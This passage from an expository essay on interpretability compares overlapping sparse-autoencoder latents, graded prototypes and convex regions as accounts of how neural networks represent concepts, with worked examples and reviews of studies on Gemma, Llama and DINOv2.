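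The number of dimensions needed therefore grows slowly with the total number of features but quickly with the number active on the same input. Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions, far below all of these figures. It may still represent many features, because the guarantee covers every possible combination, and errors on combinations that almost never occur do little harm.

The result most relevant to the overlapping-sets model concerns features that are either present or absent. A probe's output then only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold, but Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove essentially the same lower bound. The bound still holds when the probe has a bias and a ReLU. The ReLU helped in the one-dimensional example above only because the combination on which it fails is rare. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of an activation needs only about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions,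 but a network can't run such a search in a single layer.

The vector that represents a feature can also differ from the vector used to read it. For example, the representation vectors $a_{\text{cat}} = (1,0)$ and $a_{\text{happy}} = (1,1)$ are 45 degrees apart, but the probes $b_{\text{cat}} = (1,-1)$ and $b_{\text{happy}} = (0,1)$ recover both features exactly because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's representation vector. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng show that all the representation vectors in a layer can point in almost the same direction and the features can remain accessible, if the vectors are long enough. A high cosine similarity between the representation vectors for "honest" and "polite" would therefore not prove that a network confuses the two.

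*The Ball and the Box* (2026) calculates how many features a layer can hold when its width $n$ is large compared with $k \log k$, and finds that the number is exponential in $n/k$. The exponent depends on the reader's bias and on what counts as success. When a unit has to detect that several features are present together, placing its bias at the midpoint cuts the number from $m$ to $m^{1/4}$, which reduces a million features to about 32. With a suitable bias, detecting the combination takes no more room than recovering its parts, which helps the case for a model in which new categories come from the overlaps of old ones.

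### The linear representation hypothesis

All this arithmetic depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that features are directions in a network's activation space. Lee and colleagues follow a 2024 essay by Smith in distinguishing a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature the network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which only some are.

A single counterexample refutes the strong form, and researchers have found several, such as days of the week represented as points on a circle. The weak form has plenty of support. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model write about the bridge. But Lee and colleagues point out that the weak form is hard to refute, because failing to find one feature doesn't rule out the others. Finding one is also not reliable evidence that others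 can be found. In the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, other researchers found linear representations for relations whose terms often appear together in text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive.

Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the dataset. They counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, up from 5 by the end of 2022. A large share of the papers they classified assumed the hypothesis to justify a method.

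The case for overlapping sets requires only many directions in the same layer and a ReLU or probe that sets a threshold on each, not the strong form. One input can then exceed many thresholds at once.

### Concepts as sets of data points

Zhang and colleagues treat concepts as sets of data points, so for them, finding "bird" in an SAE means finding latents that are active on birds and not on other things. When a concept involves several latents, it corresponds to the data points on which all of them are active.

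They distinguish detection, separation and approximation, each more demanding than the last. Detection requires that all the chosen latents be active on every member of the concept, apart from exceptions of zero probability. A latent that is always active detects every concept, so detection alone means little. Separation also requires that every other data point leave at least one of the chosen latents inactive. Approximation applies the same test to the whole activation space, including regions without data, and allows a total error of up to $\varepsilon$. In the example with the robin, the penguin and the bat, a latent that is active wherever the first number exceeds 2.5 separates the birds from the bat. But it is also active in regions without data, such as around (100, 100), so it might approximate "bird" badly.

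Their main theorems state when separation is possible with ReLU latents. Write $C$ for the concept, $D$ for all the other data points and $\mathrm{Conv}$ for the convex hull. The bars add limit points, which makes no difference when the data are finite:

$$\text{one latent: } \mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing \qquad\qquad \text{several latents: } \mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{D} = \varnothing$$

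A latent's score before the ReLU is $w \cdot x + b$, so its score at any point on a segment is a weighted average of the scores at the two ends. If the latent is active at both ends, it is active along the whole segment. Latents that are active on every member of $C$ are therefore active throughout its convex hull, and adding more such latents can't exclude a non-member that lies inside the hull. Extra latents can exclude non-members on different sides of the hull.

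In the example, the robin is at (4,1), the penguin at (3,2) and the bat at (2,3). The concept "flightless" contains only the penguin. No single latent can isolate the penguin, because it is halfway between the other two, and any latent active on it must also be active on the robin or the bat. Two latents can isolate it if one is active where the first number exceeds 2.5 and the other where that number is below 3.5, since only the penguin activates both.

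This layer can represent "flightless" but not "flies", even though each is the complement of the other. As before, a single latent that is active on the robin and the bat is also active on the penguin between them, and the second condition also rules out any overlap of latents. Adding a third number, 1 for animals that fly and 0 for those that don't, solves the problem. The midpoint between the robin and the bat is then (3,2,1), while the penguin is at (3,2,0), so a single latent with a threshold of 0.5 on the third number can separate the animals that fly from those that don't.

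The theorems cover only overlaps of ReLU latents, and a network could group the robin with the bat, without the penguin, in other ways. A later layer could combine a latent for the robin with a latent for the bat, so that either one suffices. And in an SAE that keeps only the $k$ largest latents, a single latent can pick out the two ends of a line and skip the middle. A one-dimensional example from Zhang and colleagues fits these animals exactly. Let $t$ be the second number minus the first, plus 1, which puts the robin at −2, the penguin at 0 and the bat at 2. Suppose three latents have the scores $1$, $t+2$ and $2-t$, and the SAE keeps the largest two. The first latent is kept at the robin and the bat, but dropped at the penguin, where the other two both score 2.

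### Counting combinations

If each concept has a latent of its own, a million concepts need a million latents. Sharing makes the list much shorter. Zhang and colleagues prove that $m$ latents, with at most $r$ of them assigned to any one concept, can distinguish no more than

$$\sum_{j=1}^{r} \binom{m}{j}$$

concepts, since each concept needs its own combination. With $r = 2$, a million concepts need at least 1,414 latents. With $r = 3$, they need only 182, because 182 latents form 988,260 triples, 16,471 pairs and 182 singles, or 1,004,913 combinations in all.

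That figure is only a minimum, because two combinations can pick out the same inputs and some latents are never active together. The hull conditions must also hold. Using fewer latents also makes the network harder to interpret. In the three-latent scheme, a typical latent would take part in more than 16,000 concepts, and its strongest examples would reveal very little about any of them.

Zhang and colleagues track such sharing with a concept lattice, a structure from an older field of mathematics called formal concept analysis. For any set of inputs, one lists the latents active on all of them, then collects every input on which all those latents are active. The result is the smallest region containing the original set that these latents can define. These regions form the lattice when ordered by inclusion.

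Suppose an SAE on the earlier two-number layer has one latent active on the robin and the penguin, another on the penguin and the bat, and a third on all three. The penguin is the only input on which all three latents are active, so the lattice contains "flightless". The lattice does not contain "flies", because the only latent active on both the robin and the bat is the third, which is also active on the penguin. Someone looking for "flies" in this SAE would find "winged animal" and might not notice the difference.

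### Experiments on trained SAEs

The theorems concern latents that could exist, so Zhang and colleagues also examined latents that training produced. They used F1 to measure how well a region matches a concept. F1 combines the share of the region that belongs to the concept with the share of the concept that the region covers, and it equals 1 for a perfect match.

In an experiment on artificial two-dimensional data, one concept was surrounded by others, much like the penguin. One ReLU latent reached an F1 of 0.405, and seven together reached 0.887. In an SAE that keeps only the $k$ largest latents, one latent reached 0.441 and three together reached 0.958. These are the best results from ten training runs, so they show what is attainable more than what is usual.

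The tests on real data used ten classes of photographs and five star ratings of Yelp review sentences. Combining five ReLU latents raised the F1 for photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, from 0.446 to 0.768. Combining three raised it for one-star sentences only from 0.541 to 0.590. With ReLU SAEs, 13 of the 15 concepts got their best score from several latents. But across both kinds of SAE, 12 of the 15 got their best score from a single latent in an SAE that keeps only the $k$ largest activations. Competition between latents can apparently have the same effect as an intersection, and a good score from a single latent may depend on many other latents.

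When the training data included photographs of tench, a single latent in a $k$-largest SAE matched the category with an F1 of 0.98. When those photographs were left out, the best combination of latents still reached 0.80. Overlapping sets make this possible because a new category can be the overlap of old ones. It was an easy test, though, because tench is the class that a linear classifier separates best from the others. The ReLU version found only 61 percent of the tench photographs, although 94 percent of what it picked out was tench.

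Zhang and colleagues report an F1 of about 0.998 for a linear classifier trained directly on the activations for the photographs, against 0.897 for the best combinations from $k$-largest SAEs and 0.752 for ReLU SAEs. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, which learned from labels and was scored on its own training data. Even so, the hull conditions seem to hold almost perfectly in this space, and the SAEs' boundaries still lie elsewhere.

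The artificial data also confirmed the "flies" problem. When the region for one concept contained another whole concept, the label that best fitted the chosen ReLU latents was wrong 83 percent of the time. It was wrong only 2.5 percent of the time for concepts that lay inside another concept's region but contained no others themselves.

The largest experiment used 36 SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B and 168,964 tokens, with the first letter of each token as the concept. A linear probe identified the letter correctly 95.8 percent of the time. For each letter, the researchers took the smallest latent that was active on at least 70 percent of that letter's tokens. Only 5 percent of these latents matched their letter, and most covered nearly all of the letter's tokens plus many others. The latent for "b", for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and the researchers concluded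 that such latents stand for something like "the letter near the start". Human categories also nest, as tokens that start with "t" include those that start with "tw", but only 0.8 percent of 58,104 such pairs had latents nested in the same way.

Overlaps between latents did better when the researchers started from the SAE rather than the alphabet. They took 120 pairs of latents that were active together far more often than chance and had a language model write a short rule for the tokens each pair shared. For 31 percent of the pairs, the rule identified shared tokens in a new set of tokens with an F1 above 0.7. In one pair, one latent responded to forms of "add" and the other to verbs for arranging and sorting, and their overlap consisted of verbs such as "insert", "attach" and "delete" (F1 0.94).

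Tokens that activate one latent but not the other were harder to describe than tokens that activate both. Only 1 to 4 percent of the rules for them passed the same test, and on average these rules did no better than guessing. If latents were simply sets, the two groups of tokens should be about equally easy to describe. In most pairs, the shared tokens were the most typical examples of both latents and the others were marginal examples, a distinction that plain sets don't make.

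## The case for graded prototypes

Prototype theory is an attempt to explain why some members of a category seem better examples than others. Eleanor Rosch found her clearest exception to the classical theory in colour. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), she described a colour category as a best example surrounded by shades that resemble it less and less and belong to the category less and less.

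Rosch also asked students to rate how well the members of ten everyday categories, such as birds, furniture and weapons, fitted their "idea or image" of the category's name. The students ranked a chair above a lamp as an example of furniture, a lamp above a clock, and a clock above a telephone. They found the task reasonable and largely agreed with one another, and their ratings correlated highly with those other researchers collected later.

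These ratings predict how people perform on other tasks. As Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) recount in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, people verify category membership faster for typical items. They also name typical members more often when listing a category from memory, and more readily extend a new fact about a typical member to the rest of the category than one about an atypical member. A defender of definitions can attribute the difference in speed to recognition cues, but still has to explain where the cues come from.

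### Family resemblance

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for the source of the gradient in the attributes that members share. They took 20 items from each of six categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. Each of 400 students saw six items, one per category, and had 90 seconds to list the attributes of each. Two judges then removed attributes that were plainly false and credited items with attributes that plainly applied but nobody had listed.

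In four of the six categories, only one attribute was true of all 20 items, and in the other two none was. Three of those four attributes, such as "you eat it" for fruit, were also true of many things outside the category. The students' lists therefore supplied no workable definition for five of the six categories.

To measure family resemblance, Rosch and Mervis weighted each attribute by the number of items that had it, then scored each item by adding up the weights of its attributes. Suppose a category has four members with the attributes AB, BC, CD and DE. The weights are 1 for A and E and 2 for B, C and D, so BC and CD score 4 while AB and DE score 3. BC and CD therefore count as more typical, although no attribute is shared by all four members.

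The family resemblance scores correlated strongly with the typicality ratings. Typical items also belonged to fewer other categories, and for narrower categories such as chairs and cars, they shared fewer attributes with rival categories. Natural categories allow only correlations, so Rosch and Mervis also made up categories of letter strings and controlled how much the strings overlapped. People learned the strings with the most family resemblance more easily, identified them faster and rated them as more typical. Familiarity seems to matter less. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* points out that people may see rugs and tables every day and still consider a table much more typical furniture than a rug.

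This is good evidence that typicality is orderly and comes from the structure of the category, but weaker evidence for a stored prototype. The family resemblance score is a count over yes-or-no attributes, so the overlapping-sets model can produce the same gradient. Rosch and Mervis presented family resemblance as a description of structure, not a model of how people process categories. People also give graded ratings to odd numbers, even though odd numbers have an exact definition.

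### Prototypes and stored examples

A second rival explains typicality without any centre. In exemplar models, which Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer introduced in 1978 and Robert Nosofsky generalised in 1986, people store the individual cases they have met and compare each new item with all of them. Both kinds of model can use the same measure of similarity, which falls off exponentially with the distance $d$ at a rate $c$:

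$$s(x,y) = e^{-c\,d(x,y)}$$

They differ in what they compare the item with. If $p_k$ is the prototype of category $k$ and $E_k$ is the set of its stored cases, the evidence for the category is

$$\text{prototype: } S_k(x) = s(x, p_k) \qquad\qquad \text{exemplar: } S_k(x) = \sum_{e \in E_k} s(x,e)$$

In either model, the probability that a person chooses category $k$ is $S_k(x)$ divided by the total over all the categories on offer.

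Prototype and exemplar models give different answers in the earlier example of a two-number layer. If the prototype of "flying animal" is the average of the robin (4,1) and the bat (2,3), it is (3,2), which is also the penguin's position. The prototype model therefore rates the penguin as a perfect example of a flying animal. An exemplar model compares each animal with the robin and the bat separately instead of averaging them. With $c = 1$, it correctly gives the robin a higher score (1.06, made up of 1 for its match with itself and 0.06 for its similarity to the bat) than the penguin (0.49).

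People can learn categories of this kind, and exemplar models tend to fit their answers better when people study a handful of items repeatedly. Prototype models tend to do better early in learning and with large categories whose members scatter around a clear centre. In one such study, by David Smith and John Paul Minda, participants learned categories of dot patterns, each a distorted copy of an original. The copies were all at similar distances from the original, so if participants judged patterns by comparing them with stored copies, as exemplar models assume, typicality should decline only gently away from the centre. In the participants' answers it declined steeply, as the prototype model predicts.

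A mind or a network could show typicality effects whether it has one central point per category, a few, or one for each case, so these effects alone don't establish that it has only one.

### Conceptual spaces

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces gives prototypes a geometry by representing an object as a point in a space whose dimensions stand for qualities, such as hue or sweetness. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024), which expresses the theory using category theory, explains that the space factors into simpler spaces called domains, such as colour, taste and sound. "Red" is a region in the colour domain and places no restriction on the other domains. *Y & X* (2026), a study of related logics, adds that once the relevant qualities are fixed, learning a concept amounts to finding its boundary.

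Gärdenfors's main claim is that natural concepts, roughly those that many languages have a common word for, occupy convex regions. If two shades are red, every shade on the straight path between them is red too. A learner can then generalise from a few examples by filling in the space between them. The claim does not extend to every possible concept. The overlap of two convex regions is convex, but their union may not be, so the region for "red or green" may not be convex.

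Convex regions follow from prototypes if each point goes to the nearest one. A point $x$ is closer to prototype $p$ than to prototype $q$ when

$$\|x-p\|^2 < \|x-q\|^2, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad 2(q-p)\cdot x < \|q\|^2 - \|p\|^2$$

The squared length of $x$ cancels, leaving a flat boundary halfway between the prototypes. With several rivals, the region of $p$ is the overlap of several half-spaces, one for each rival, so it is convex. With the bird prototype at (4,1) and the mammal prototype at (1,4), the rule reduces to "bird if the first number is larger", which puts the penguin with the birds and the bat with the mammals.

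Each region is still graded by distance from its prototype. But the derivation requires similarity to fall off at the same rate around every prototype. If it fell off twice as fast around "bird" as around "mammal", the bird region would be a disc and the mammal region would be everything outside it, so the mammal region would not be convex.

### Typicality in deep linear networks

Saxe and colleagues explain how a network could acquire prototypes, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. Their network receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to predict its properties, such as "can fly". It has one hidden layer, and each of its two steps only multiplies by a matrix, so the output is $\hat y = W^2 W^1 x$. A single matrix could compute the same function, but using two changes the course of learning.

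What the network learns depends on the matrix $\Sigma$ of correlations between items and properties. A standard method, singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into a sum of distinctions:

$$\Sigma = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u^\alpha (v^\alpha)^{\top}$$

Each distinction $\alpha$, such as bird against fish, has a strength $s_\alpha$, a number $v_i^\alpha$ for every item $i$ and a number $u_m^\alpha$ for every property $m$. After training, the hidden layer has an axis for each distinction, and item $i$'s position on that axis is proportional to $v_i^\alpha$. Saxe and colleagues define $v_i^\alpha$ as the item's typicality. Typical birds and typical fish lie near opposite ends of the axis, and a rose lies near zero.

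The vector $u^\alpha$ plays the part of the prototype. Let $o_{mi}$ be the value of property $m$ for item $i$, and $P$ the number of items. For each distinction,

$$v_i = \frac{1}{P s}\sum_m u_m\, o_{mi} \qquad\qquad u_m = \frac{1}{P s}\sum_i v_i\, o_{mi}$$

An item's typicality is its match with the prototype, and the prototype is the average of all the items, weighted by their typicality.

Suppose we score a sparrow, a penguin, a salmon and a trout +1 or −1 for feathers, a beak and flight. The strongest distinction has the prototype (0.63, 0.63, 0.46), and $Ps$ is 3.08. The sparrow has all three properties, so its typicality is their sum, 1.72, divided by 3.08, which is 0.56. The penguin can't fly, so 0.46 is subtracted instead of added, and its typicality is 0.26. Both fish lack all three properties and have a typicality of −0.56. Substituting these four typicalities into the second equation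 gives the same prototype.

Earlier definitions of typicality were circular, because finding a category's prototype required knowing its members, which in turn required knowing which properties counted. Here the statistics of the items determine all three at once. They also produce the contrast with rival categories that Rosch and Mervis observed, because an item lies further toward the bird end of a bird–fish axis if it lacks the properties of fish.

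The theory also predicts the order of learning. Starting from small random weights, the two-layer network takes a time of

$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

to bring a distinction within $\varepsilon$ of its final strength, where $\tau$ sets the speed of learning. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a distinction of strength 4 takes $1.5\,\tau$ and one of strength 2 takes $2.6\,\tau$. In a network with a single matrix, the factor $1/s$ disappears and the times are $6.0\,\tau$ and $5.3\,\tau$, so both arrive at about the same time. Broad distinctions are stronger than narrow ones in hierarchical data, which is why the deeper network separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. In between, it may predict for a while that a salmon can fly. Children make mistakes of the same kind, such as believing that worms have bones.

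Some categories are too faint to learn at all. Suppose a category consists of $K_o$ items that tend to share $K_f$ features, among $N_o$ items and $N_f$ features overall. Each of its features occurs with probability $p$ inside the category and $q$ outside. For categories that do not overlap, Saxe and colleagues define coherence as

$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

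The network fails to learn a category with a coherence of 1 or less, and above that it learns more coherent categories better. This threshold is low enough that a category of 40 items and 40 features, out of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, exceeds it with a coherence of 1.26 if the first factor is 1.

In simple hierarchies, the theory always predicts an advantage for the broadest categories, but people are quickest to name things at a middle level, such as "bird" rather than "animal" or "robin". Saxe and colleagues can reproduce this preference only by assuming that middle-level categories are unusually different from one another.

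The result strongly supports graded typicality, since no one built the gradient into the network. It less clearly supports a prototype model in which typicality depends on distance from the prototype. Typicality here is a position along an axis, like the reading from an emotion vector, so the extreme items are the most typical. In the example, the sparrow and the penguin are equally far from their average position of 0.41, so they would be equally typical if typicality were distance from that average, but they differ in typicality on the axis. In this respect the theory is closer to the feature directions of the overlapping-sets model, without the threshold.

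### Measuring convexity in trained networks

Gärdenfors's claim is easier to test on large networks because it concerns the shape of regions. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) devised two scores to test it in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*.

The Euclidean score starts from two inputs that a model assigns to the same class. Ten evenly spaced points on the straight segment between their activations are passed through the rest of the network, and the score is the share that ends up in that class. The graph score allows for curved data. Each activation is linked to its ten nearest neighbours, and the score is based on the shortest path through these links between two activations from the same class. It is the share of intermediate points on that path that belong to the class. Two activations with a direct link score 1, and two with no path between them score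 0.

The researchers applied both scores to five networks trained on images, speech, text, wrist movements and pictures of blood cells. None of the networks had learned the classes being tested, so the researchers trained a linear layer on each network's last hidden layer to supply the labels. The number of classes ranged from 4 kinds of physical activity to 1,000 kinds of object in photographs.

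Random labels give a graph score of about $1/C$ for $C$ classes, and all the networks scored significantly higher. In the movement network, the Euclidean score rose from about 80 percent in the first layer to 100 percent in the last. Fine-tuning, in which the whole network learns the classes, generally raised the scores further.

The researchers prove that a linear layer always divides the space just before it into convex regions, so the final score of 100 percent was guaranteed and only the earlier layers can provide evidence. The graph score stayed below 100 percent even in the last layer, perhaps because some classes consist of several separate clumps. If so, a category with several centres would describe those classes better than one with a single prototype.

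Classes whose regions were more convex before fine-tuning also tended to have higher recall afterwards, meaning that the fine-tuned network found a larger share of their members. The correlation was 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the Euclidean one. Tětková and colleagues call the association strong, but correlations of that size account for only about 5 percent of the variation. When a later version of their paper appeared in *Nature Communications*, Jensen (2025), in *Peeking inside AI brains machines learn like us*, made the stronger claim that the more convex the regions are, the better the model learns a specialist task.

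Convexity may also correlate with how closely a network's judgments match people's. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) reports this correlation in vision transformers, using a task in which people pick the odd one out.

These results fit Gärdenfors's theory, but a convex region doesn't need a centre or graded membership. A crisp partition with flat boundaries passes both tests just as well, because the scores depend only on whether a point is inside a class, not on how deep inside it is.

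### Archetypes and attention heads

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, argue that the machinery of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, favours central points. They studied DINOv2, an image model that treats each patch of a picture as a token. They began with a sparse autoencoder of 32,000 latents, eight of them active per token. Its vectors were less independent than the theory of superposition suggests, and the tokens of a single image lay close to a smooth surface of few dimensions.

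The alternative they propose is the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. An archetype is an extreme example, such as a clear case of a rabbit or of brown. Archetypes come in groups, perhaps one for kinds of animal, one for colours and one for textures. An activation takes a weighted average within each of a few groups and adds up the results:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{j} z_{ij}\, a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1$$

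Here $S$ is the small set of groups in use, $a_{ij}$ is archetype $j$ of group $i$, and $z_{ij}$ is its weight. The weighted averages of one group's archetypes fill the convex hull of those archetypes. Adding every point of one hull to every point of another gives the Minkowski sum of the two hulls. For example, the Minkowski sum of a horizontal segment and a vertical one is a rectangle.

One argument for graded prototypes comes from how attention works. Attention moves information between tokens in a transformer. An attention head computes a "value" vector for every token and a set of weights that are positive and sum to one. Its output is the weighted average of the values, so it lies in their convex hull. A layer has several heads, each of which applies a matrix to its average, and the layer adds the results. A matrix maps one convex hull to another, so the total lies in a Minkowski sum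 of hulls, one per head.

The mathematics is sound but leaves two gaps. A head computes new values for each image, so its hull changes with the input, but the hypothesis requires a fixed list of archetypes. An activation in a transformer also contains more than attention outputs, because each layer adds to the activations it receives and has other units besides the heads.

Fel and colleagues tested the hypothesis on the last layer of DINOv2 in several ways, including archetypal analysis. This method rebuilds every token in an image as a weighted average of a few archetypes, each of them a weighted average of the image's own tokens. This is the special case of the hypothesis with only one group. About ten archetypes per image were enough to match the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error. Points in a high-dimensional space rarely lie inside the convex hull of so few others, so the tokens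 of an image must be close to a small, flat-sided shape.

The comparison somewhat favors the archetypes, because they are fitted separately to the 261 tokens of each image, while the autoencoder uses the same list for all images. Ten archetypes that describe one photograph well do not necessarily include a general archetype of a rabbit.

Another test compared routes between pairs of tokens. Straight lines soon left the region where real tokens lie. Paths through neighbouring tokens stayed close to it, but this is almost guaranteed, since they run from one real token to the next. The straight-line result is awkward for the idea that the data fill a Minkowski sum of convex shapes, because such a sum is itself convex and so contains every straight line between its points. Fel and colleagues allow for this by supposing that different inputs use different groups, so that the data fill a union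 of such sums.

The paper describes its results as "compatible evidence, not proof", and notes that other geometries could produce the same patterns. It also proves that activations alone do not generally reveal which hulls were added together. For example, a regular hexagon is both the sum of two triangles and the sum of three segments. DINOv2 may also be a favourable case for finding prototypes. Its training compares images, and separately hidden patches, with 128,000 learned prototypes, so some prototype structure may come from the training method, much as crisp classes in neural collapse come from exclusive labels.

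### Regions in language models

For language models, the best evidence comes from Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*. They describe activation space as a collection of overlapping clouds, each with a centre and a few directions in which it spreads. The statistical name for the method is a mixture of factor analysers. An activation from region $k$ has the form

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon$$

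where $\mu_k$ is the centre, the columns of $W_k$ are the region's own directions of variation, $z$ gives the position along them, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Each cloud is a Gaussian, densest at its centre. With $C_k$ as the matrix that describes its spread, density falls as the following quantity grows:

$$(x-\mu_k)^{\top} C_k^{-1} (x-\mu_k)$$

This is a prototype model that scales distance by how far a region spreads in each direction. If a region spreads three times as far in one direction as in another, a point three units from the center in the first direction is as typical as a point one unit from the center in the second. The method also computes the probability that an activation came from each region. These probabilities express confidence about which region the activation came from, not its degree of membership in each.

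Shafran and colleagues fitted 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions each, to 100 million activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Llama-3.1-8B. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", whose directions separated sports leagues from government committees. Others covered a broad theme, such as film and fiction. The centre of that region made genre words in general more likely, and its directions picked out fantasy, television or spy stories. Gemma had more narrow regions and Llama more broad ones, so the kind of category the method finds depends partly on the model.

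Large concepts usually spanned several regions. Emotions, for example, formed a neighbourhood with separate regions for happiness and surprise. Of 670 regions checked, 61 percent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20 percent with all three. A concept with several local centres falls between the single-prototype and exemplar models, and it need not be convex.

The researchers compared their regions with published sparse autoencoders for the same models. When they split activations into parts and weighted each part by its length, 96 percent of the total was interpretable with regions and 29 percent with autoencoders. This gap is less informative than it looks, because the regions split an activation into only two parts, a centre and an offset, and human annotators judged the offset by whether it placed the activation among similar neighbours. For the autoencoders,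 a language model judged whether the stored description of each active latent suited the context, which is probably a stricter test.

A benchmark of interventions gives a fairer comparison. It tests whether a method can locate the part of an activation that carries a particular piece of information, so that changing this part changes the model's answer accordingly. Three of the tasks concern an entity's continent, country or language. The fourth concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. For both methods, a procedure trained on labelled examples chose which components to use. The last column shows DAS, which uses labels to search for the information directly.

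| Model and task | Sparse autoencoder | Regions | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma: language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma: country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma: answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama: continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama: language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama: country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama: answer position | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

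The regions beat the autoencoders on all eight tasks and came close to DAS on most of the factual ones. These scores are stronger evidence than the convexity scores or the archetype test because they depend on changing the model's behaviour. In most settings the centres also steered the models better than autoencoder latents, though a plain written prompt worked better still.

Shafran and colleagues then repeated the benchmark on Gemma with the centres alone. Accuracy on the three factual tasks hardly changed, at 86 percent for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country, but accuracy on the position of the answer fell from 80 percent to 39. An activation's nearest centre is apparently enough to recover a category such as "in Asia", but the model encodes an answer's position in differences within a region, which a prototype alone would represent only as variation in typicality.

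## Where the three models agree and where their predictions differ

Much of the evidence for each model also fits the other two, because simple algebra turns one model into another. The nearest-prototype rule, for instance, is a linear classifier with the same form as a multiclass linear probe. The squared length of the activation $x$ cancels when we compare its squared distances to any number of prototypes, as it did for two in the derivation of convex regions. The nearest prototype $p_k$ is therefore the one with the largest value of $w_k \cdot x + b_k$, where $w_k = 2p_k$ and $b_k = -\|p_k\|^2$.

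Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, derive this result for networks that learn new classes of images from a handful of examples. The network maps each picture to a vector and averages the examples of a class to get its prototype. It then gives a new picture the probabilities

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\|x-p_k\|^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|x-p_j\|^2}}$$

The method was right 68 percent of the time when choosing among five unfamiliar classes, with five examples of each. Snell and colleagues suspect that a linear rule is enough because the earlier layers can learn any curvature the task requires. *From Link Prediction to Linear Community Detection* (2026) proves a slightly more general version, in which the prototypes belong to a longer list of scores computed linearly from the original vector, and the rule is still linear in that vector.

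In the example with the robin, the penguin and the bat, the bird prototype is (4,1) and the mammal prototype is (1,4). Both have a squared length of 17, so the offsets cancel when we subtract the mammal score from the bird score:

$$(8x_1 + 2x_2 - 17) - (2x_1 + 8x_2 - 17) = 6(x_1 - x_2)$$

We can turn this difference into a degree between 0 and 1 by multiplying it by 0.25 and applying the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-u})$. Thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 then give two different crisp sets of birds.

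| Animal | Bird minus mammal | Degree | Cut at 0.8 | Cut at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin (4,1) | 18 | 0.99 | bird | bird |
| Penguin (3,2) | 6 | 0.82 | bird | not a bird |
| Bat (2,3) | −6 | 0.18 | not a bird | not a bird |

These degrees do not determine where the prototypes are. If we move the bird prototype to the penguin's position and the mammal prototype to the bat's, the difference becomes $2(x_1 - x_2)$. If we also change the factor from 0.25 to 0.75, all three degrees stay the same. The robin still scores 0.99 and the penguin 0.82, although the penguin is now the most typical bird. A probe's output can therefore fit a prototype model very well without showing which member is most typical.

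### From prototypes to sets and back

*Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (2015) describes classifiers in which every prototype has a label and several prototypes can share the same one. Suppose the robin and the bat are prototypes for "flies" and the penguin is a prototype for "does not fly". The points nearest to the penguin then form a strip, with "flies" on both sides of it. So with enough prototypes, a nearest-prototype rule can represent even a category with a gap in the middle, which no single flat boundary can pick out.

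Applying a threshold to degrees of membership gives a crisp set, and raising the threshold gives a smaller set inside it. The degrees can't be recovered from one such set, but they can be recovered from the whole nested family, because an item's degree is the highest threshold it passes. Crisp sets are also a special case of graded ones, with 0 and 1 as the only degrees.

Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022), in *The Conceptual VAE*, use a definition of graded concepts that covers both cases. For any points $x$ and $y$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1, the degree of membership $c$ must satisfy

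$$c(tx + (1-t)y) \ \ge\ c(x)^{t}\, c(y)^{1-t}$$

A graded concept is convex if, whenever $x$ and $y$ both have a degree of membership of at least some threshold, such as 0.8, so does every point between them. The points that meet any given threshold therefore form a convex region, as Gärdenfors's theory requires. A bell curve around a prototype satisfies this definition, but so does the logistic function of a linear score, which has no centre, so a concept can be convex and graded without having a prototype.

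Crisp sets can also produce graded similarity. For example, a robin has all four of the yes-or-no features feathers, wings, flight and laying eggs, while a penguin has three and a bat has two. If we write each animal as a list of ones and zeros, the squared distance between two animals is the number of features on which they differ, which is 1 for the robin and the penguin and 2 for the robin and the bat. Counting an animal's features is therefore equivalent to measuring its distance from a prototype at (1,1,1,1). With 20 features, the similarity can take 21 values, which would look smooth in most experiments.

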